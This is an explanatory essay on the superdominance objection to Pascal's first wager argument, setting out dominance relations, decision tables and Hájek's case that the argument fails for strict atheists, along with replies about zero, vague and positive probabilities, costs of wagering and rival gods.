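# The Superdominance Objection to Pascal's First Wager

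## Pascal's first argument and the kinds of dominance

Pascal's wager is an argument for betting that God exists, even if nobody can prove it. It comes from the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), the unfinished notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), published in 1670. Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had offered proofs of God's existence, but Pascal doubted that reason could settle the matter and asked instead which choice better serves a person's interests. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the theory of rational choice.

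Pascal gives more than one argument for betting on God. The famous one weighs an infinite reward against a finite stake and requires a probability for God's existence. In an earlier one, which uses no probabilities, Pascal argues that you gain everything if you bet on God and are right, and lose nothing if you are wrong. Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that this first argument is invalid as it stands, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. If God does not exist, the two bets turn out equally well, so a strict atheist, who gives God's existence probability 0, has no reason to prefer either. The objection is named after superdominance, a relation between options that the argument seems to rely on.

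### The passage in "Infinite—nothing"

The argument appears in a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing", number 233 in W. F. Trotter's 1910 translation. Pascal left his notes pinned in bundles, and Hacking described this fragment as two sheets covered on both sides with writing that runs in every direction and is full of corrections. Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, suggests that the state of the manuscript may explain why parts of the fragment are so hard to interpret.

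Pascal begins with two possibilities, that God is or that He is not. "Reason can decide nothing here", he writes, and he pictures a coin landing heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance. He lists what a player has to lose (the true and the good) and what a player has to stake (reason and will, knowledge and happiness). Since the player must choose, he thinks neither choice offends reason more than the other, so he decides the matter by considering happiness. He then weighs the bet on God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." He concludes that one should bet on God without hesitating.

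According to Hájek, to wager for God is to take up religious practices and a way of life that foster belief, and to keep to them until death. Anyone who does not start doing this wagers against God. He finds four arguments for wagering in the fragment. This argument is the first, the next two use probabilities, and the last concerns gain in this life. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson class three of the four as dominance arguments, although "Pascal's Wager" usually refers to the argument from expected utilities.

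### Decision tables, uncertainty and risk

In a decision table, each row is an option open to the chooser, and each column is a state, a way the world might be that the chooser does not control. An option and a state together determine an outcome. The cell where they meet contains the outcome's utility, a number for how much the chooser values it.

In a decision under uncertainty, the chooser assigns no probabilities to the states. One choice can still be obvious, as in an example from Hájek. A magician is about to toss a coin you know nothing about. It might be fair or biased, or have the same face on both sides. Betting is free, and a correct bet wins $1. A bystander will also pay you $1 for betting on heads, whether or not you win.

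| Your bet | Heads comes up | Tails comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $2 | $1 |
| Tails | $0 | $1 |

The least you can get by betting on heads is $1, which is also the most you can get by betting on tails. You seem to have every reason to bet on heads, even though you have no idea how likely heads is. But if the coin lands tails, the two bets pay the same.

In a decision under risk, the chooser assigns a probability to each state and can then calculate expected utilities. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a game costs $1 to play and returns $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to you. Playing leaves you $2 up or $1 down, so its expected utility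 is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Not playing has an expected utility of 0, so the theory recommends playing. If the prize drops to $2, playing also has an expected utility of 0, so the options tie and you may rationally take either. Hájek's objection depends on a tie of this kind.

### Hacking's reading and McClennen's

Hájek represents Pascal's first argument with a table that he takes from the decision theorist Edward McClennen:

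| Wager | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| For God | Gain all | Status quo |
| Against God | Misery | Status quo |

The cells contain words rather than numbers because the argument requires only a ranking. Gaining all is better than the status quo, which is better than misery. The size of these differences does not matter to the first argument, so the difficulties with infinite utility do not affect it.

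Hacking's *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972) divides the fragment into three arguments and treats this one as an argument from dominance. If God exists, wagering for God brings everything and wagering against brings misery. If God does not exist, both bring the status quo. Wagering for God is therefore better in one column of the table and no worse in the other. A common rule of decision theory is to choose an option that dominates all the others in this way, if there is one. With that rule as a premise, Pascal's conclusion follows immediately. Hájek, in *Blaise and Bayes*, reports that Hacking considered all three of his reconstructions valid, but argues that none of them are.

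In his 1994 chapter "Pascal's Wager and Finite Decision Theory", McClennen read the passage as a decision under uncertainty and saw a different relation in the table. The worst outcome of wagering for God is the status quo, which is also the best outcome of wagering against God. So no outcome of wagering against God is better than any outcome of wagering for God, even when the two outcomes belong to different states.

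Dominance requires Pascal to rank the two outcomes within each column of his table. On McClennen's reading, the argument relies on superdominance, which also requires him to rank outcomes in different columns. In particular, he has to hold that an unbeliever fares no better if God exists than if God does not. The word "misery" secures that ranking. A critic who doubts that God would make unbelievers miserable could reject the ranking and still accept that wagering dominates.

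### The relations defined

Call the two options A and B. The discussion of the wager uses five relations between them.

- A weakly dominates B if A is at least as good as B in every state and strictly better in at least one.
- A strictly dominates B if A is strictly better than B in every state.
- A superdominates B in McClennen's original sense if every outcome of A is at least as good as every outcome of B.
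- A superdominates B in Hájek's encyclopedia sense if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's best and, in at least one state, A is strictly better than B.
- A superduperdominates B if A's worst outcome is strictly better than B's best.

Finnigan, in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, credits McClennen with coining "superdominance" and notes that McClennen's version does not require A to be strictly better in at least one state. Hájek added that requirement. He calls the stronger relation "superdominance+" in *Blaise and Bayes* but "superdominance" in his encyclopedia entry. From here on, "superdominance" means the stronger relation.

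The added clause excludes only tables in which every outcome has the same value. Suppose that every outcome of A is at least as good as every outcome of B, but that A is strictly better in no state. In any state, A's outcome is at least as good as B's best outcome, which is at least as good as B's outcome in that state. Since A's outcome is not strictly better than B's there, all three are equal. This holds in every state, so all the outcomes in the table are equal. Each option then superdominates the other in McClennen's sense, which would be an odd ground for choosing either. Pascal's table meets both definitions, since gaining all is far better than misery.

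The next table applies the relations to two-state cases. The first row gives Pascal's outcomes illustrative numbers: 10 for gaining all, 0 for the status quo and −10 for misery.

| A's payoffs | B's payoffs | Weak | Strict | McClennen's original | Superdominance | Superduperdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | −10, 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 10, 2 | 5, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
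| 10, 0 | 5, 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3, 2 | 2, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 2 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |

Superduperdominance implies all the other kinds of dominance, because if A's worst outcome is strictly better than B's best, A is strictly better in every state. Superdominance implies weak dominance, because if A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's best, A is at least as good in every state. Strict dominance also implies weak dominance.

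Strict dominance and superdominance do not imply each other. If A has payoffs of 10 and 2 in the two states and B has 5 and 1, A strictly dominates B because it is better in both states, but it does not superdominate B because its worst outcome (2) is worse than B's best (5). In Pascal's table, wagering for God superdominates wagering against, but does not strictly dominate it because the two tie in the second column. Even strict dominance and superdominance together do not imply superduperdominance. If A has payoffs of 3 and 2 and B has 2 and 1, A meets both conditions, but it does not superduperdominate B because its worst outcome only equals B's best.

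Finnigan finds a much older example of superduperdominance in the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, a record of teachings that scholars date to around 400 BCE. In it, the Buddha advises householders who cannot know whether actions bear fruit in a later life. People who accept karmic rebirth can be expected to behave well, and the wise will praise them for it in this life. People who deny it can be expected to behave badly, and the wise will censure them. If there is a next life, good rebirths also follow for the first group and bad ones for the second. The worst result of accepting rebirth, praise and no next life, is therefore strictly better than the best result of denying it, censure and no next life. The argument assumes that conduct follows belief. If a denier behaved well, they would escape the censure, and the best result of denying rebirth would no longer be worse than the worst result of accepting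 it.

Writers on the wager do not all use these labels in the same way. Paul Saka's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "super-dominance argument" for a table in which believers receive an infinite reward if God exists and 250 units of happiness if not, while unbelievers receive an infinite punishment if God exists and 200 units if not. In Hájek's vocabulary this is superduperdominance, because the believers' worst outcome (250) is better than the unbelievers' best (200). Saka assumes that believers enjoy the comforts of religion while unbelievers suffer angst, so his table lacks the tie at the centre of Hájek's objection.

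### When the choice affects the probabilities

Dominance reasoning compares two choices, A and B, while holding the state of the world fixed. If A does at least as well as B in every possible state, the conclusion is to choose A. This reasoning is sound only if the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states, a condition called act-state independence.

A student who dislikes revising for an exam might value a pass at 10 if she hasn't revised and 5 if she has. She might value a fail at 2 if she hasn't revised and 1 if she has.

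| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do not revise | 10 | 2 |
| Revise | 5 | 1 |

Not revising strictly dominates revising. But suppose that her probability of passing is 0.1 if she does not revise and 0.9 if she does. The expected utilities are then:

- Do not revise: (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2) = 2.8
- Revise: (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.6

The dominated option is much better. The comparison within each column was correct, but her choice largely determines which column she ends up in.

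Superdominance makes a reversal of this kind impossible. An option's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities in its row, with the probabilities as weights. An average cannot fall below the lowest number that goes into it or rise above the highest. So if A superdominates B, then whatever the probabilities are, and however much they shift with the choice:

expected utility of A ≥ A's worst outcome ≥ B's best outcome ≥ expected utility of B

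Using the illustrative numbers for Pascal's table, suppose God's existence has probability 0.1 if you wager for God and 0.9 if you wager against. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of 1, and wagering against has one of −9. The inequalities in the superdominance chain allow equality, so superdominance guarantees that A's expected utility is at least as high as B's, but not that it is higher. Superduperdominance makes the middle inequality strict, which guarantees that A's expected utility is higher.

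Finnigan writes that superdominance gives "even more reason to wager for God" than dominance does. The student's case suggests that the extra reason lies in how robust the recommendation is, since the gain is the same under both descriptions of the table.

How much this matters for Pascal depends on whether his two states might not be independent of the choice. Decision theorists disagree about how to treat such cases. Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* presents Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory as an improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier theory because it also covers acts and states that are probabilistically dependent. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given the act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek raises the possibility that God helps people to wager for Him, which would make God's existence more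 probable given that you wager for Him than given that you wager against Him.

That dependence favours the wagerer. For a reversal, refusing to wager would have to count as evidence that God exists, and it is hard to think of a natural story in which it would. Causal decision theorists use probabilities that reflect how far an act influences the states. Going to mass does not bring God into existence, so on their approach the states are presumably independent of the act, and ordinary dominance reasoning is safe in this respect. Superdominance does protect Pascal's argument against a reversal, but he may seldom need that protection.

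Wagering for God can have the lower expected utility if the table changes in the way McClennen's reading forbids. For example, a lenient God might give unbelievers a pleasant afterlife worth 5 and believers one worth 10, with the status quo still worth 0. Wagering for God remains weakly dominant, since it yields more if God exists and the same if he does not. It no longer superdominates, because an unbeliever does better with this God than a believer does without one. If the probability of God's existence is again 0.1 given a wager for God and 0.9 given a wager against, the expected utilities are 1 for wagering and 4.5 for not wagering. Those probabilities are far-fetched, but the dominance rule would still recommend wagering. The argument therefore needs act-state independence as a further premise on Hacking's reading, but not on McClennen's, provided that unbelievers fare no better with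 God than without.

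## Why superdominance does not make wagering obligatory

If wagering for God superdominates wagering against, its expected utility is at least as high, whatever the probability of God's existence. But Pascal draws a stronger conclusion. He tells the reader to wager "without hesitation", which rules out a tie. Hájek objects that the two options do tie for a strict atheist.

### The argument and the strict atheist

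On McClennen's reading, Pascal's first argument has three premises:

1. You must either wager for God or wager against God.
2. If God exists, wagering for God brings everything and wagering against brings misery. If God does not exist, both bring the status quo. Gaining all is better than the status quo, which is better than misery.
3. If one option superdominates the other, rationality requires you to choose it.

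It follows that rationality requires you to wager for God. Pascal does not state the third premise, but he needs something like it to get from the table to his conclusion. Hájek describes a person for whom the first two premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is therefore invalid without the third premise. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but the premise is false.

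Suppose gaining all is worth 10, misery −5 and the status quo 0, and let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of 10p and wagering against God has an expected utility of −5p, so wagering for God is better by 15p.

| p | Wager for God | Wager against God | Advantage of wagering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

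A strict atheist can accept every number in Pascal's table, including the rewards and punishments God would give if he existed. But they assign probability zero to God's existence, and if God does not exist, wagering for him and wagering against him have equal value in the table. Standard decision theory therefore permits the atheist to wager either way, and Hájek denies only that they must wager for God.

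A bigger prize makes no difference when p is zero. If gaining all were worth a million, the advantage would be 1,000,005p, which would still be zero. The same is true of an infinite prize, because on the usual convention infinity multiplied by zero is zero. Hájek makes this point about Pascal's later argument from infinite reward in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At probability 0, only the payoffs if God does not exist matter, and in the first argument those are the same whether or not a person wagers for God.

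The same tie can arise with the magician's coin, which Hájek used to make superdominance look compelling. If heads has probability q, the expected payment is 1 + q dollars for a bet on heads and 1 − q dollars for a bet on tails, so betting on heads is better by 2q dollars. For someone who has inspected the coin and found tails on both sides, q is 0 and either bet has an expected payment of $1. Betting on heads seemed obviously right because you knew nothing about the coin and so could not rule heads out.

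### What would oblige everyone

These examples suggest a general condition. Let a be the amount by which wagering for God beats wagering against if God exists, and let b be the corresponding amount if God does not exist. Suppose that the utilities are finite and that the choice does not affect p. Then:

advantage of wagering = pa + (1 − p)b

The advantage is a when p is 1 and b when p is 0, so it can be positive for every p from 0 to 1 only if a and b are both positive. If they are both positive, the advantage is positive for every such p, because a weighted average of two positive numbers is positive. In Pascal's table, a is 15 and b is 0.

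The table alone therefore obliges everyone only if wagering against God is strictly worse in every state, which is strict dominance. This is a consequence of Hájek's objection and not his own wording. It means that superdominance is neither necessary nor sufficient. An option that pays 10 and 2 does not superdominate one that pays 5 and 1, but its advantage is 1 + 4p, which is positive even for a strict atheist. Pascal's option does superdominate its rival, and the strict atheist escapes. (If the choice could affect the probabilities, strict dominance would not be enough either, and only superduperdominance would oblige everyone.)

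Pascal could instead add the premise that p is greater than 0. The advantage is then positive for every remaining p exactly when a is positive and b is not negative. Pascal's table only just meets this condition, because b, the advantage in the second column, is 0.

With that premise, the argument does not need an infinite reward. Even if the probability that God exists is one in a billion, wagering has a tiny but positive advantage, and the person who wagers is supposed to lose nothing by it. The later argument allows that wagering may involve a loss, which the reward must outweigh. Hájek and Jackson point out that even then a large finite reward would be enough for any real audience. In a finite audience, someone assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a reward large enough for that person is large enough for everyone else who assigns a positive probability. The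 first argument involves no loss to outweigh, so the reward need not even be large.

### Hájek's later verdict

In his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, Hájek writes that rationality "seems to require" choosing a superdominating option when no probabilities are available. In a note to that sentence, he calls this "too quick" and refers to his 2012 chapter, *Blaise and Bayes*. There he starts from McClennen's reconstruction and strengthens superdominance in two respects, both of which he considers faithful to Pascal's text, but concludes that the argument is still invalid. According to the note, the chapter considers increasingly strong senses of superdominance, and none is strong enough to make rationality require the superdominating option.

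The condition derived above gives one reason to expect this result. Finnigan quotes Hájek's remark that winning everything is better than each outcome of wagering against God, not merely as good. In the numbers used here, 10 is greater than both −5 and 0. Superdominance could be defined to include this strict inequality, and Pascal's table would satisfy the definition, but b would still be 0. Any relation that holds in Pascal's table is compatible with a tie in the second column, because the table has one.

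In *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2018) again judges that all three arguments Hacking distinguished are invalid. He also reviews twelve valid reformulations of the wager, each of which changes either the table or the decision rule, and notes significant departures from Pascal's own reasoning. A separate objection about mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, applies to the argument from infinite reward. Antony Duff made this objection in 1986, and Hájek also argued for it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

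### Must the probability be positive?

Pascal does assume a positive probability that God exists later in the fragment. Hájek objects that Pascal presents the first argument as if it were complete without that assumption. Anyone who adds it has to explain what is wrong with assigning probability 0 to God's existence.

One explanation appeals to regularity, the principle that a person should give probability 0 only to impossibilities. Hájek and Jackson note that certainty that God does not exist may seem dogmatic, since the evidence is hardly that decisive. They add that even if God's existence is either necessary or impossible, people with limited cognitive powers should arguably avoid extreme probabilities. Similarly, they think a person should not give probability 0 or 1 to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, even though it is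 either necessarily true or necessarily false.

Graham Oppy, a philosopher of religion, and others point out that strict atheists may insist that it is rational to give God's existence probability 0. An atheist might argue that the very idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is contradictory, so that reason alone shows there is no God. This atheist does not violate regularity, which permits probability 0 for impossibilities. Some Bayesians would defend a wider range of atheists, because they hold that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Giving God's existence probability 0 and its denial probability 1 meets that requirement.

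The comparison with Goldbach's conjecture is the better answer to the first kind of atheist, because it only requires showing that a fallible person should not be certain of a disputed philosophical argument, not that the concept of God is coherent. That demand seems fair, but it is a substantial claim about how far people should trust their own reasoning, and nothing in Pascal's table supports it.

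Regularity also has difficulties. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the standard theory gives its decay at that instant a probability of 0. Neiva, in *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, raises another difficulty, about learning. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for updating, a person who learns a fact gives it probability 1 and its denial 0, even if the denial was possible. Neiva therefore accepts regularity only for the probabilities a person starts with. An atheist who holds that God's existence is logically incompatible with suffering, and who learns that there is suffering, could start with a positive probability for God's existence and arrive at 0 by following the rule.

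The radium atom also complicates Hájek's objection. If a possible event can have probability 0, a strict atheist might still regard God's existence as possible. Hájek and Jackson write that such a person may be unmoved by calculations of expected utility but should be moved by Pascal's dominance argument. A free ticket that pays $10 if the atom decays at exactly noon gives this view some support. The ticket's expected value is zero, but you could win and you cannot lose, so it seems sensible to take it. You have no such reason to take a free ticket that pays $10 if 2 + 2 = 5, because you could not win.

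Expected utility does not distinguish between the two tickets, but a dominance rule used to break ties would. The objection is therefore most secure for atheists who think God's existence impossible. Hájek and Jackson also say that objections from zero, imprecise and undefined probabilities do not affect the dominance argument, though it faces other objections. That is hard to reconcile with Hájek's encyclopedia entry, in which probability 0 makes the argument invalid, unless Hájek and Jackson mean only people who think God's existence possible.

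Perhaps few people can avoid the obligation to wager this way in practice. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, reports that Hájek himself doubts whether most professed unbelievers are sceptical enough to count as strict atheists.

### Assigning no probability

Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing might mean that nobody should assign any probability to God's existence, including 0 and 1/2. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek explains this with Pascal's image of the distant coin. We know that an ordinary coin is fair, but we know nothing about this one, so we lack the evidence to assign even a probability of 1/2. If this is right, the strict atheist is wrong to assign any probability at all. Hájek calls the argument with this premise "apparently valid".

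However, the premise contradicts Pascal's later assumption that the probability is positive. Without a probability there is no expected utility, so saving his first argument this way would require Pascal to give up his most famous one, the argument from infinite reward.

A defender of Pascal might require only that nobody assign probability 0. Some people could then assign a positive probability and others no probability at all, so this requirement is consistent with the later argument. But it brings back the dispute about whether strict atheists are irrational.

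The word "apparently" also matters, because the note that calls Hájek's verdict "too quick" is about decisions without probabilities. One difficulty is that someone can decline to assign a probability to an outcome without thinking the outcome is possible. In the magician's bet, you have no probability for heads, but you still think heads might come up. An atheist could dislike putting numbers on beliefs and still be convinced that God's existence is impossible. The rewards in the first column would give that person no reason to wager.

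Another difficulty comes from a suggestion, which Duncan attributes to Hájek, that a person with no probability for a state could be treated as having a completely vague one. It would cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so zero would still be included. Duncan rejects the suggestion because conditionalization could never narrow such a range, and he doubts that anyone's uncertainty is that rigid.

### Ranges that include zero

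Many beliefs are too vague for an exact probability. Someone selling a house may think it at least as likely as not that they will get the asking price. Duncan represents this opinion as a range from 1/2 to 1. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers people whose range for God's existence starts at 0. Each exact value in a range is a "precisification" of the vague opinion. Hájek argues that if strict atheists are a problem for Pascal, so are "the strict atheistic precisifications" of a vague opinion.

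His main target is the argument from infinite reward, where the tie makes a difference. Duncan reports that Hájek grants Pascal's conclusion if believers do at least as well as unbelievers in a world without God. Believers are then better off if God exists and no worse off if he doesn't. The first argument assumes this, so the same reasoning would oblige someone with a vague probability for God's existence to wager, but not a strict atheist.

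Other rules give different answers. Suppose the range of probabilities for God's existence runs from 0 to 0.2. In the table with 10, −5 and 0, the expected utility of wagering for God is then between 0 and 2, and that of wagering against is between −1 and 0. Neiva examines five rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities, which give the following results for these figures.

| Rule | An option is permissible if | Result |
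|---|---|---|
| MaxiMin | no alternative has a higher minimum expected utility | Must wager for God |
| MaxiMax | no alternative has a higher maximum expected utility | Must wager for God |
| E-admissibility | some probability in the range makes it at least as good as every alternative | Either |
| Maximality | for each alternative, some probability in the range makes it at least as good | Either |
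| Interval dominance | its maximum is at least as high as the minimum of every alternative | Either |

The three permissive rules allow a person to wager against God only because the person's range includes 0. Wagering for God is better at every other value, so the dispute is about whether that single endpoint is enough to make wagering for God optional.

Duncan thinks it cannot. He treats the person as uncertain which probability in the range to use, and applies rules for choice under uncertainty to the expected utilities. Two of these rules favour wagering for God with the range above. One is to minimise the greatest possible regret. Someone who wagers against God could fall short by as much as 3 (15 × 0.2), while someone who wagers for God could not fall short at all. The other is to compare weighted averages of each option's best and worst expected utilities, and wagering for God has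 the higher average whatever the weights.

Duncan also criticizes a rule that Hájek proposed, on which one option is definitely better only if every value in its range is higher than every value in the other's. He imagines two free lottery tickets, one with an expected value between $0 and $2,000 and the other with an expected value between $1,999 and $5,997. Under Hájek's rule neither ticket is definitely better, because the ranges overlap by a dollar, but surely anyone should take the second. In Pascal's case the ranges overlap only at 0, so neither option is definitely better under the rule there either. The example is a good reason to reject the rule, but it is weaker evidence against E-admissibility, which compares the options at the same probability and so takes account of the exact tie at 0.

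Duncan also replies that a range starting at 0 is itself dogmatic. Conditionalization never raises a probability of 0, so the bottom of the range would stay at 0 whatever the evidence. Duncan is not a believer, but he says that a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky, would change his mind. He also notes that a person with such a range would refuse to pay a penny for a bet that returned $100 million if God exists. Neiva agrees and adds that if such a range ever narrowed to a single value, that value could only be 0.

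This is persuasive against people who regard God's existence as an open question, but less so against someone who suspects that the concept of God is contradictory. They could take the voice as evidence of a very powerful being and still doubt that any being could be God. The philosopher Susanna Rinard's defence of Pascal has a similar limit. As Neiva explains, she holds that rational people never give a contingent proposition, one that could be true or false, a probability as low as a contradiction's. But philosophers of religion commonly think that God exists necessarily or not at all, in which case her principle doesn't apply to God's existence.

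Hájek and Jackson mention that the range can exclude 0 by starting at an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Infinitesimals can undermine the argument from infinite reward, because a small enough probability can cancel the infinite prize. But they don't affect the first argument, since 15 times a positive infinitesimal is still greater than zero.

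## Whether wagering costs nothing

For the strict atheist, the two bets tie only if they turn out equally well in a world without God. Pascal's table gives both the status quo there, but his text suggests that the person who wagers for God gives something up.

### The opponent's reply

Immediately after telling the reader to wager without hesitation, Pascal imagines an opponent who agrees that everyone must choose but adds, "I may perhaps wager too much." Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the worry to be that someone who wagers for God loses something if God does not exist. Pascal has already listed "the true" among the things a player can lose and error among the things to shun, and a person who bets on God and is wrong has made an error. Pascal also speaks of a stake, which seems to include the player's worldly life. He says that reason is "no more shocked" by one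 choice than by the other, but that concerns the moment of choosing and does not mean that someone who chooses wrongly loses nothing.

Suppose that wagering for God costs 1 if God does not exist, and that the other utilities stay as they were.

| Wager | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| For God | 10 | −1 |
| Against God | −5 | 0 |

Wagering for God is now worse in the second column, so it no longer dominates wagering against God in any sense. Which choice is better depends on p, the probability that God exists. Wagering for God gains 15 in the first column and loses 1 in the second, so it has the higher expected utility only if 15p > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/16. For someone who gives God's existence a probability of 1/100, the loss in the second column changes wagering for God from better by 0.15 to worse by 0.84.

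The cost objection therefore excuses many more people than the objection from probability 0, which excused only strict atheists. A smaller cost lowers the threshold but does not remove it. If the cost is c, the threshold is c/(15 + c), so even a cost of 0.1 excuses anyone whose probability is below 1/151. A bigger prize also lowers the threshold, although it made no difference to strict atheists. If gaining all were worth 1,000, a cost of 1 would give a threshold of 1/1,006.

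If wagering means giving something up, Pascal has to weigh that loss against the possible gain. He needs probabilities to do this, so he moves to expected utility. In his second argument, he assumes that the chances of gain and loss are equal and that wagering stakes one life. If the prize were two lives, the expected prize would equal the stake. If it were three, the expected prize would be one and a half lives, and a player who had to play would be imprudent not to stake the one life. The actual prize is an eternity of happy life, so Pascal concludes that the case for wagering is stronger still. In the third argument, he no longer needs equal chances, because an infinite prize outweighs a finite stake at any positive, non-infinitesimal probability.

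Pascal also gives a rule that a bet is fair when the ratio of the stake to the net gain equals the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Hájek shows in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this rule agrees exactly with expected utility. In the table above, the stake is 1 and the net gain is 15, so the bet is fair when p/(1 − p) = 1/15, which again gives p = 1/16.

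### Stochastic dominance

Some philosophers distrust expected utility when a small chance of an enormous prize determines the choice. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes relying on stochastic dominance instead. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff, it is at least as likely to yield that much or more, and for some payoff it is more likely to do so. Unlike the dominance relations in Pascal's first argument, stochastic dominance uses probabilities rather than comparing the options state by state.

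Tarsney applies it to two versions of the wager. In both, declining gives 10 for certain, and wagering gives a 1% chance of an infinite reward. Otherwise, the wagerer gets 9 in the costly version and 10 in the costless version. The chances of reaching each level are as follows.

| Payoff of at least | Decline | Costly wager | Costless wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
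| 11 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The costless wager does at least as well as declining at every level and better at every level above 10, so it stochastically dominates declining. Almost no decision theorist permits choosing a stochastically dominated option, so wagering is required. But if the 1% falls to 0, the two columns become identical and wagering is no longer required, as was the case for the strict atheist.

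The costly wager is less likely than not wagering to yield at least 10 but more likely to yield at least 11, so neither option stochastically dominates the other. Expected utility theory still requires wagering, because a 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. Tarsney holds that any option is permissible if nothing stochastically dominates it, so on this view a person may decline. This is much more controversial than the principle that stochastically dominated options are impermissible. That very weak principle is enough to require a free wager of anyone who gives God a positive probability, but if wagering costs one unit, Pascal needs the full strength of expected utility theory.

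People are usually uncertain about how well things will go for reasons unrelated to the choice they face. Tarsney argues that this background uncertainty can create stochastic dominance where there was none, which helps Pascal. Declining was attractive because it guaranteed 10, but someone whose total might turn out hundreds of units higher or lower anyway has no such guarantee. In one of Tarsney's examples, the background payoff follows a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with long tails) and differs from its centre by 1,000 units on average. A 1% chance of an infinite reward then stochastically dominates any certain payoff up to slightly more than 10. For a person with that much background uncertainty, a cost of 1 would not excuse declining the wager, though a cost of 20 still would.

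### Gods who punish the wager

Someone might grant that wagerers lose nothing if there is no god and still reject Pascal's table because it leaves out other gods. Denis Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in the same way. The most damaging addition to the table for the dominance argument is what the philosopher Michael Martin called a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar but less arbitrary god, the Professor's God, who rewards people for remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who take up belief out of self-interest, as Pascal asks his readers to do.

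If the religious life Pascal recommends also counts as wagering for the perverse master, the table becomes:

| Wager | Pascal's God exists | Perverse master exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| For God | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Against God | −5 | 10 | 0 |

Wagering for God is better in the first column, worse in the second and tied in the third, so it does not dominate wagering against. It does not superdominate either, because its worst outcome, −5, is lower than the best outcome of wagering against, 10.

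Rival gods are a bigger problem for this argument than for the later argument from infinite reward. Hájek points out that in the later argument a rival must offer an infinite reward to matter, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin. The first argument has no such requirement. A minor god who treated believers in Pascal's God very slightly worse than unbelievers would break dominance, however improbable that god was, because dominance doesn't depend on how probable each possibility is.

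Defenders of Pascal usually reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, and Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods with no tradition behind them. James Franklin holds that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that these Parisians knew about Islam, Judaism, several kinds of Protestantism and the religions of the New World.

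If the probability of Pascal's God is p and that of the perverse master is q, wagering for God is better by 15(p − q). It also stochastically dominates wagering against God when p > q. Tarsney gives a similar case with infinite rewards and punishments, where both expected utilities are undefined but the option with the higher chance of reward and the lower chance of punishment still stochastically dominates. So the reply from probability can succeed, and it seems reasonable to think the perverse master less likely than the God of an established religion. But a defender of the first argument cannot use this reply, because that argument starts from the claim that reason can decide nothing and uses no probabilities.

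### Gain in this life

At the end of the fragment, Pascal asks what harm could come of wagering for God. He answers that the person who does so will be faithful, humble, grateful, generous, truthful and a sincere friend. They will give up "poisonous pleasures, glory and luxury" but will have other pleasures, and he promises that they will "gain in this life". Hájek's encyclopedia entry represents this with a new table.

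| Wager | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| For God | Gain all (best) | Gain in earthly life (second best) |
| Against God | Misery (worst) | Earthly life (third best) |

With the earthly gain included, the worst outcome of wagering for God is strictly better than the best outcome of wagering against. This is called superduperdominance. If the earthly gain is worth 2 and the other utilities are 10, −5 and 0, the expected utility of wagering for God is higher by 15p + 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that God exists. The difference rises from 2 when p is 0 to 15 when p is 1, so even a strict atheist, who sets p at 0, has to wager for God. Hájek accepts the argument as valid even if God's existence might be impossible, but adds that it is hardly a wager any more, since the gain is certain.

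The argument combines two kinds of benefit that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes. Heaven is a truth-dependent benefit, because believers receive it only if God exists, while gain in this life is truth-independent, because they receive it either way. William James wrote in 1896 that, according to religion, "we are better off even now" if we believe, and his followers can extend this claim to a world without God.

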